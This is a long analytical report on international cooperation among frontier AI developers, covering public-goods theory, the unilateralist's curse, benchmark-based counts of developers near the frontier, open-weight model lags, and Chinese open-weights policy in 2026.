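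Secrecy makes cooperation harder in AI than in these other cases. Players in the public-good experiments saw the group's total contribution after each round, and scientists can detect CFCs in the air far from the factory that released them. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists eventually used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody can measure a training run that way, so an additional AI developer is harder to monitor than an additional CFC producer was.

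Members of the Montreal Protocol also had time to recruit more countries. More than eight years passed between its signing and the end of most CFC production in rich countries. Moonshot, by contrast, was about four to six months behind the leading AI companies when it released K3. If today's leaders made an agreement, they would not have years to recruit other developers before those developers reached the capabilities it was meant to control.

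Differences in size could make cooperation easier. The players in most of these experiments had identical resources and incentives, whereas a few companies and two governments hold much of the power over advanced AI. The United States and DuPont show how much a large participant can do to get an agreement started, but the Khan network shows that a much smaller one can still do serious damage by selling what the others have agreed to withhold.

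## Which AI agreements fail if one developer stays out?

How much one outsider matters to an agreement depends on how the members' efforts combine, which varies widely among AI agreements. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network could do so much damage because a buyer may need only one willing seller. A small country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would have done far less, because it would have added only its own CFCs to the air.

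### How efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that a group gets the sum of what its members contribute to a public good. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared this summation rule with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, for example when each landowner maintains one stretch of a sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, for example when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

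If three developers contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the group gets 16 units under summation, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If a fourth developer joins and contributes 1 unit, the group gets 17 units under summation, 1 under the weakest-link rule and still 9 under the best-shot rule.

The incentives differ too. A member of a weakest-link group cannot free-ride, because if it does less than the others, it gets less itself. Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal amount least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation, and most under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules on volunteers,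 and the results strongly supported these predictions.

A weakest-link group can still do badly. If one member wants no more than 3 units and another wants 5, they end up with 3, as the diagram in Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to his paper implies. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg add that when members don't know one another's costs, several outcomes are possible and even the best is inefficient.

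AI developers can gain more by breaking an agreement than Hirshleifer's members, who only save some effort by doing less. A developer that publishes a powerful model's weights also gains users, so it may prefer to break an agreement even though everyone, including itself, loses the protection. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applied these distinctions to global problems such as deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio and limiting climate change. It covered "mutual restraint", meaning agreements about what states should not do, in a separate chapter from weakest-link goods. An agreement to withhold weights belongs partly to both categories.

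Many cases fall between the pure types. *Transnational Public Goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) examines two of them. The smallest contribution matters most for "weaker-link" goods and the largest matters most for "better-shot" goods, but in both cases the other contributions also count. The paper finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on both.

### Four kinds of AI agreement

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2021) distinguishes AI problems that depend on a single actor from those that depend on a combination of actors. The four agreements below fall at different points between the two.

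An agreement on **withholding dangerous weights** comes closest to the weakest-link rule. Once Moonshot had published K3's weights, Anthropic and OpenAI could not keep a model of that capability from the public by withholding their own. But only developers that have a dangerous model can break such an agreement, so a developer two years behind can publish all its weights without affecting the agreement.

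Later releases can also add to the harm done by the first. K3 needs a lot of hardware, so an equally capable model that ran on a single machine would reach many more people. This makes withholding more of a weaker-link good, so members may still have reason to hold back after one of them has published. An agreement that lasts a year before someone breaks it also gives everyone else a year to prepare defences.

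**Pacing** fails only if a holdout, a party that refuses to join and can undermine the agreement, is close enough to catch up. If the leaders stop for a year, a developer six months behind that keeps its usual speed catches up halfway through the pause. A developer two years behind is still a year behind when the pause ends. If the leaders only halve their speed, the six-month gap takes a year to close. A follower may also slow down when it has less to copy. An agreement to pause therefore has to include every developer whose lag is shorter than the pause, so a longer pause needs more members.

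**Incident reporting** follows the summation rule fairly closely. If thirty developers each have a 95 per cent chance of filing a report, they will file 28 or 29 on average, and if one stays out, the others lose only that developer's report. The loss is small if others have already reported the same fault, but it could be serious if the outsider is careless and has the most to report.

Only one developer needs to find a safety technique that anyone may use. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five developers, 65 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with thirty. These figures assume that all the developers keep looking, although each would prefer another to pay for the search. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that safety "may be underfunded by default" for this sort of reason, and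 describes a jointly funded research project that would make its safety findings available to everyone.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Whoever first deploys an AI far more capable than people would then be more likely to know how to give it the right goals. However, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) points out that some safety work also advances capabilities, so publishing it could spread capabilities that another agreement is meant to contain.

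Discovering a safety technique is also easier than getting everyone to use it. If one badly built system could cause a catastrophe, the technique protects the world only when every developer of such systems uses it, which makes this a weakest-link problem. This is a reason for broad membership in the long run, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends so that the project's research influences development around the world.

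| Agreement | Closest rule | If one developer stays out | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold dangerous weights | Weakest link | Fails if the outsider has such a model and publishes it | More chances of a release |
| Pace development | Weakest link among those close behind | Fails if the outsider can catch up during the pause | Harmful if their lag is shorter than the pause |
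| Report incidents | Summation | Loses that developer's reports | More reports, with some overlap |
| Find a safety technique for anyone to use | Best shot | Loses one possible discoverer | More chances of a discovery, but more temptation to wait |

### The chance that everyone complies

Adding developers does the most harm to agreements that need every party to comply. If n parties each comply independently with probability p, the chance that all of them comply is pⁿ. With the earlier figure of 0.95 for p, that chance falls from 0.77 for five parties to 0.60 for ten and 0.21 for thirty. For the agreement to have a 90 per cent chance of holding, each party would need about a 97.9 per cent chance of complying if there were five parties, and about 99.65 per cent if there were thirty.

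One unreliable party can reduce an agreement's chance of success more than many reliable ones. If a developer with a 50 per cent chance of complying joins the original five, the chance that all of them comply falls from 0.77 to 0.39. It would take thirteen or fourteen newcomers, each with a 95 per cent chance of complying, to lower it as much.

Real developers do not decide independently, which changes the figures considerably. At one extreme, a single event such as a war scare might determine what all of them do. If they all comply in 95 per cent of cases and all break the agreement in the rest, the agreement has a 95 per cent chance of holding, whether it has five members or thirty.

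Suppose, in a case between these two, that relations are calm four times out of five and each party then has a 0.99 chance of complying. In a crisis, the chance drops to 0.79. Each party is still 95 per cent reliable overall, but the chance that all comply is now 0.82 for five parties, 0.74 for ten and 0.59 for thirty. The number of parties still matters, though much less than before. Counting developers therefore exaggerates the danger when many of them answer to the same government or depend on the same investors. But these developers will also tend to fail together, so an incident-reporting scheme could lose most of its reports at once.

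A developer that values an agreement only if everybody complies will also consider how likely the others are to comply. If each party complies independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all the others comply is 0.81 in an agreement of five and 0.23 in an agreement of thirty. A developer that wants at least even odds would stay in the five-party agreement but leave the thirty-party one, and others who foresaw this would have even less reason to stay. Inspections could reverse this by giving each developer good evidence that the rest are complying.

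### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can make a dangerous release without breaking a promise or acting selfishly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. All of them want what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that spraying would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, so the country most optimistic about spraying decides for everyone.

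In their model, each party estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each party has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that the action would help. The chance that at least one of N parties makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

or about 50 per cent with four parties, 82 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with thirty. Nobody in the model is biased towards acting. With more parties, the highest estimate simply tends to lie further above the truth.

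Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did more harm than good.

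Open weights could produce the same pattern, since some companies sincerely believe openness makes AI safer while others consider it reckless. Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to developing superintelligence and fear that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. They note that even developers who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The model probably overstates the effect of numbers, because developers who study the same tests and read the same research tend to make the same mistakes. Thirty such developers behave more like a smaller number of independent judges. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16 per cent however many developers there were, but none of them would recognise the mistake.

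The unilateralist's curse can also prevent action. When every party must approve something, such as a treaty that every signatory has to ratify, the most pessimistic party can block it. A growing number of developers could therefore make a harmful release more likely and a useful treaty that needs all their signatures less likely.

### Remedies and an objection

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias toward acting. The parties could start by sharing evidence and arguments, but they may not know who the others are, may be unable to share dangerous information safely, or may still disagree afterwards.

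A party can also correct its own estimate by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, much as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the winner has overestimated the prize. In one example, helpful and harmful actions are equally common, and a party should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when one other party could act, or 1 when three others could. The correction depends on knowing roughly how many others could act, and nobody has a reliable count of the people who hold copies of an open-weights model.

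The parties can instead let someone else decide, for example by law or majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The halt lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. A national law can settle such a question within one country, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that the most permissive country may then decide for the rest. If the United States banned the release of certain model weights and China allowed it, the weights would still become public.

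A vote also requires deciding who can take part. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. For example, a poll of developers with dangerous models would leave out a company that had refused to build one.

The principle can also block good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession in arguing against them. In the principle's defence, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg.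 Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

The objection has more force for some AI decisions than for others. A company acts alone when it publishes an incident report against its competitors' wishes or is the first to stop training. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse is milder when an action can be undone. A company can correct a mistaken report or resume training, but it cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded.

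## How many developers are near the frontier, and is the number growing?

The number of developers "near the frontier" depends on which kind of agreement they would need to join. A pause has to cover the developers close behind the leaders, while an agreement to withhold dangerous weights has to cover every developer past a certain level of capability, even those now far behind the leaders. These two groups differ in size and have grown at different rates.

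### Three counts on one index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a capabilities index that combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the score for each model that best predicts its results. A model can be scored without being run on every benchmark.

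Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as new results come in, so scores from different editions are not comparable. The table below uses only the September 2026 edition and covers models released up to 2 August 2026. The last column shows how long before 2 August a model first beat the developer's best score.

| Developer | Home state | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
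| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | Leader |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | Level, within a point |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 157.3 | 5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 154.6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Flash 0731 (July 2026) | 154.4 | 8 |
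| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | 154.3 | 8 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 153.9 | 8 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.0 | 8 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small (July 2026) | 150.2 | 10 |
| MiniMax | China | M3 (June 2026) | 147.8 | 12 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 143.1 | 16 |
| Mistral | France | Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 142.5 | 19 |
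| Microsoft | United States | Phi-4 (December 2024) | 131.0 | 23 |

The strictest count includes only developers whose models match the best one. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, qualify if scores within one point of each other count as equal, a convention Epoch AI uses when comparing countries.

Moonshot and Alibaba were also within six months of the leader, which makes four developers in two states. But Google, DeepSeek and Meta scored less than a point below GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of six months earlier. If those scores are also treated as equal to GPT-5.2 Pro's, the count rises to seven, still in two states.

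The loosest count includes every developer that has passed a fixed level, such as the 126.2 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. All fourteen developers in the table have passed that score. Eight are American, five are Chinese and one is French.

The count of fourteen is probably too low, because a model is scored only if it has results on enough benchmarks. Tencent and Xiaomi have no scored model in the table, although NDTV, citing a tabulation by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, lists both among China's ten leading AI companies. In September 2026, those ten companies launched 16 models and the big American developers launched or updated at least ten, so the order has probably changed since August.

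### Which counts have grown

The same edition of the index also covers older models, which makes it possible to repeat the counts for 2 August in earlier years.

| Developers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the best model (within one point) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Within six months of it | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Within twelve months of it | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Past GPT-4's level | 5 | 10 | 14 |

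The last count can only rise, because GPT-4's level is fixed and a developer that has passed it keeps the ability. Even if the company closes, its staff still know how they did it.

The first count can fall when one developer releases a better model, even if the other developers' models are as capable as before. On 6 August 2025, OpenAI and xAI were level, with xAI's Grok 4 0.6 points behind OpenAI's o3-pro. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored three points more than Grok 4, and the count dropped from two to one. No more than two developers were level with the best model at any point between March 2023 and August 2026.

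The number of developers within six months of the frontier has hardly changed either. Counting scores within a point as equal gives six developers in 2024, six in 2025 and seven in 2026. Some of the developers have changed, with Meta and Mistral in the group in 2024 and Moonshot and Alibaba in 2026. Staying this close now requires faster improvement. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so six months of progress is now about 7 points, up from about 3.

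The number of developers has grown most clearly among those up to a year behind the frontier. One year after GPT-4's release, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model at its level. Seven developers had matched OpenAI's o1 a year after its release in December 2024, and ten had matched GPT-5 within a year. Capabilities have therefore spread faster since 2023, but this has increased the number of followers, not the number of developers at the frontier.

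The number of states with developers near the frontier has barely changed. No count in any of the three years includes more than three states, and when there are three, they are always the United States, China and France. France's Mistral was within six months of the leader in August 2024 but 19 months behind two years later. Google DeepMind is based in London, and one Epoch AI comparison lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. But its owner is American, so an agreement between the United States and China could still cover every developer within a year of the frontier in August 2026.

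### A more crowded leaderboard

LM Arena, a public website, gives a stronger impression of growth. It shows users answers from two models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) examines the site's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. It uses the eight categories with ratings throughout that period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

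Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, and the gaps to the twentieth and fiftieth shrank by 61 and 66 per cent. Because one developer can hold several places, Raman and colleagues also counted developers. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. On the usual Elo scale, a model 100 points behind the leader should win about 36 per cent of their comparisons, and a model 200 points behind about 24 per cent.

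The study also examines how developers close the gap, using 106 occasions on which one of twelve developers replaced its highest-rated model. For every extra 10 points by which a developer had trailed the best rival in a category, its new model improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category.

Chance could produce some of this pattern, because a model with unlucky votes looks weak at first and its successor then looks like a big improvement. To measure this, Raman and colleagues randomly split a set of real votes in half and compared the ratings from each half. Chance alone produced about 1 point of apparent improvement for every 10 points of gap, too little to explain the result.

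Raman and colleagues caution that their data cannot show that competition on the leaderboard caused the convergence, or that differences in ratings matter much in actual use. The study is also difficult to use for counting developers, because a leaderboard can become more crowded by including more companies, and because voters may be unable to tell which of two good answers is better. Their votes would then bring the ratings together even if one model were far better at hard problems.

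Epoch AI's index gives some support to this second doubt because it shows no similar increase in developers near the top. Eight developers were within ten points of the best model in August 2024, seven in August 2025 and eight in August 2026. The leaderboard is good evidence that more developers now make models people like about as much as the leader's, but weaker evidence that more developers can match the leader on the difficult technical work that safety agreements mostly cover.

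### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations have estimated the average lag of groups of developers, usually those that publish their weights or those based in China. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the best open-weights models an average of three months behind the best models of any kind, or about 7 points on its index. Its next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months and 8 points (with a range of 7 to 11 points). Epoch AI also found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months.

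The estimates put Chinese models seven months behind and open-weights models only three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models in that period had open weights. Much of the difference comes from how the estimates treat uncertainty. For the open-weights estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under this lenient test, the lag for 2026 was four months. It rose to six when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score outright.

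The stricter figure fits the index's overall trend better. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Lags on particular skills can be longer or shorter than the average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares how well Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and earlier closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

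AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot follow a long plan.

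The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weights model at cyber tasks when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

It isn't clear that the gap in cyber capabilities is still closing. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber capabilities. Six to seven months before mid-October was March or April, so the best open model may only just have been reaching the frontier's level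 before that jump. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't prove that the gap widened.

Outside cyber, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind in September 2026 at judging photographs of flat-pack furniture assembly, a test of visual and spatial reasoning. None of these results suggests that followers as a group have caught up or shows them falling far behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the lag of open models as roughly constant, even though many of their developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute.

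### The choice of tests

A model's lag can differ greatly between indexes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index weighted towards everyday usefulness. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses version 4.1 of this index, as it stood on 17 June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, against 60 for Claude Fable 5, and matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind at its release, about twice as long.

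Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. scaling01 calculates that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 suggests that developers who want a higher score can easily target such public tests. Moonshot's own comparison had a similar emphasis, with 24 of its 35 published benchmarks testing vision or work as an agent and none testing cyber or biological capabilities.

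Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Followers may have more to gain than leaders from training for well-known tests. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Distillation may contribute, since Epoch AI notes that distilled models can do well on a chosen set of benchmarks and less well in general. In an older case mentioned by gleech, the Yi model from the Chinese company 01.AI scored eight points lower on fresh questions.

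Chance also affects a lag measured from a single model. The 90 per cent confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier usually takes about four months to rise by those five points, which is almost as long as K3's lag.

### Release dates and internal dates

Published lags are measured between release dates, but a developer can use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Mythos Preview has no score on Epoch AI's index, so the frontier in that table does not include it. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the measured gap too small.

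Followers also hold models before release, so only the difference in holding times matters. If a leader holds a model for ten weeks and a follower holds its own for four, the true gap is six weeks longer than the gap between the releases. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month.

This affects the number of frontier developers as well as the lag. Two companies whose released models score the same may have very different unreleased models, and outsiders can't tell which company is ahead.

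### Looking back and looking forward

Most published lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag would measure how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but AI capabilities often advance in jumps.

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-R1. Measured backward on Epoch AI's index, Chinese developers were 3.9 months behind. But no Chinese model scored higher than o3 until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release. The backward measure can also give the longer lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, Chinese developers were 6.0 months behind by that measure, but K3 passed it 5.3 months later.

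For the most recent models, the forward-looking gap can only be forecast. scaling01 extended the trends of individual Chinese companies to estimate when they would match Mythos Preview. The central estimates were 8.6 months after its release for Moonshot and 8.8 months for Z.ai, with a combined range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. These forecasts assume that each company keeps improving at its recent rate, and they use an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

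The forward-looking gap is the relevant one for a pause. Suppose the American companies had stopped for six months on the day o3 came out. Judging by the backward-looking gap, Chinese developers would have caught up about two months before the pause ended. At their actual pace, which they kept while American models were still improving, they would have needed until more than three months after it ended.

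## How do open weights add to the number of capable actors?

The counts so far include only organisations that train their own models. When one of them publishes its weights, people who could never have trained such a model can download a copy the same day. Whether this makes agreements harder depends on what those people can do with the model.

### What a release hands over

A release begins when the developer uploads the model's files to a public site, usually Hugging Face. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a range of access, from internal use through paid online services to the publication of weights, data and code. The most important boundary is the publication of the weights, because the developer then loses the ability to update the filters on a downloaded copy, cut off the person using it or shut it down.

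Models vary widely in how much hardware they need to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China, and needs so many chips that mainly companies, universities and governments can run it. Other people can pay a cloud provider that runs a copy. In August 2026 Alibaba released a far smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under a permissive licence, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports. It has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as K3. Stored as compactly as K3's, they would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A model of that size is less capable, but many more people can run it.

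*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a senior engineer at Z.ai as saying that publishing the largest models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the compute to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has enough compute, already has stronger models. This may hold for threats from other states, but a criminal group can do damage by running a single copy on rented chips. The engineer may also have a reason to play down the risk, since Z.ai is in the business of publishing weights.

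Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of new examples. This costs much less than the original training, though a model as large as K3 still needs a lot of hardware. Companies fine-tune models to suit their own products, but the same technique can remove safeguards. A closed service usually has several layers of protection: the model is trained to refuse some requests, separate filters check requests and answers, and staff watch for suspicious accounts. Downloaded weights don't come with the filters or the staff, and further training can erode the refusals. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that standard tests often fail to detect this.

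Developers can try to leave dangerous abilities out before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did this with hacking skills in its Hy4 model, as did Moonshot in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing such material from training makes misuse harder but that no method eliminates the risk. Someone with suitable data and enough hardware can train an ability back in.

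If a developer discovers that its open-weights model is more dangerous than it thought, it can delete the original files, but copies will remain online. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that such a withdrawal would have no practical effect. The US government could make Fable 5 unavailable because Anthropic ran the model itself. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that an open-weights model cannot have such a switch, and the bill in effect exempts these models.

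Open weights give recipients a model's capabilities as of its release date, but not the staff and chips needed to produce the next model. The developer may also keep its training data and methods private, and a downloaded copy doesn't improve unless its holder improves it.

### Users, adapters and new developers

Most recipients simply use the model. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in the first part of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The number of users must be far smaller, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but even one user per thousand downloads would make two million. A few users are criminals. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's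 model against organisations in 14 countries, though they could have used either DeepSeek's own service or a downloaded copy.

Adapters alter a model and offer the result as their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. Most of these are probably minor variations, but some adapted models are national projects. Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched that month as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from the government's AI programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that Qwen is the base for another model from the same programme and for Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

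Projects like these make the field look more crowded than it is. Rakuten can adapt DeepSeek's model for Japanese customers, but unless it can train a much stronger model itself, it has to wait for DeepSeek or another developer to publish one.

A new developer can use published weights to build a rival model by continuing the training, copying the model's design, or generating training examples with a downloaded copy, which no one can cut off. This helps companies that already have chips and skilled staff more than it helps beginners. There is little sign that open weights have turned newcomers into frontier developers, since the number of developers within six months of the frontier hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. Open weights may have contributed to the growth in the number of developers up to a year behind the frontier.

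### Why developers publish their weights

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, says DeepSeek's R1 changed management's mind by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from paid access. Openness also helped the company enter the American market, because customers there did not trust a Chinese company's online service but could run a downloaded model on their own machines.

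A shortage of compute is another motive for releasing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. If a company short of compute releases its weights, others can host the model and outside developers can improve it. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can tune their products to a model whose weights they have.

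American law doesn't prevent developers from publishing model weights. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule didn't cover published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

American and European companies have also published open-weight models. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, and OpenAI followed that August with gpt-oss, the first language model weights it had published since GPT-2 in 2019. Mistral presents openness as a way for France to avoid depending on foreign technology. An opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attributes Nvidia's and Microsoft's support for openness to commercial interest, since they sell chips and cloud services whichever model their customers run. Global Times is not a neutral source, but the companies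 do have this incentive.

However, Transpacifica estimates that by July 2026 Chinese companies supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models. These companies could stop releasing weights if their interests changed. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed, then published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 13 August 2026 (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). By November it had launched a newer flagship without releasing its weights. Chinese media described a disagreement inside the company that January, in which engineers wanted full release and managers were more concerned about revenue from paid access.

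### Chinese policy in 2026

China's government has encouraged open weights while preparing to limit them. In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Ten days later, in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) supported open source but also called for new laws, technical monitoring, emergency response systems and measures "to forestall loss of control".

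Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was Xi's first public reference to losing control of AI in particular. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took the speech to mean that China would keep open source for now but test models more strictly before release. She also thinks Beijing sees a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The day before the speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese models strengthens China's bid to write international rules through WAICO.

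Chinese standards bodies are drafting rules for the release and reuse of open models. Alibaba Cloud helped write one draft, a voluntary standard for the platforms that host these models, according to China Policy. Some legal scholars want compulsory limits. Under a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers would only have to register basic models, but frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. The most sensitive technology would generally stay closed.

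On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on the technology behind its most advanced AI models. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, the controls would apply to a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Foreigners could still use such models through websites and cloud services.

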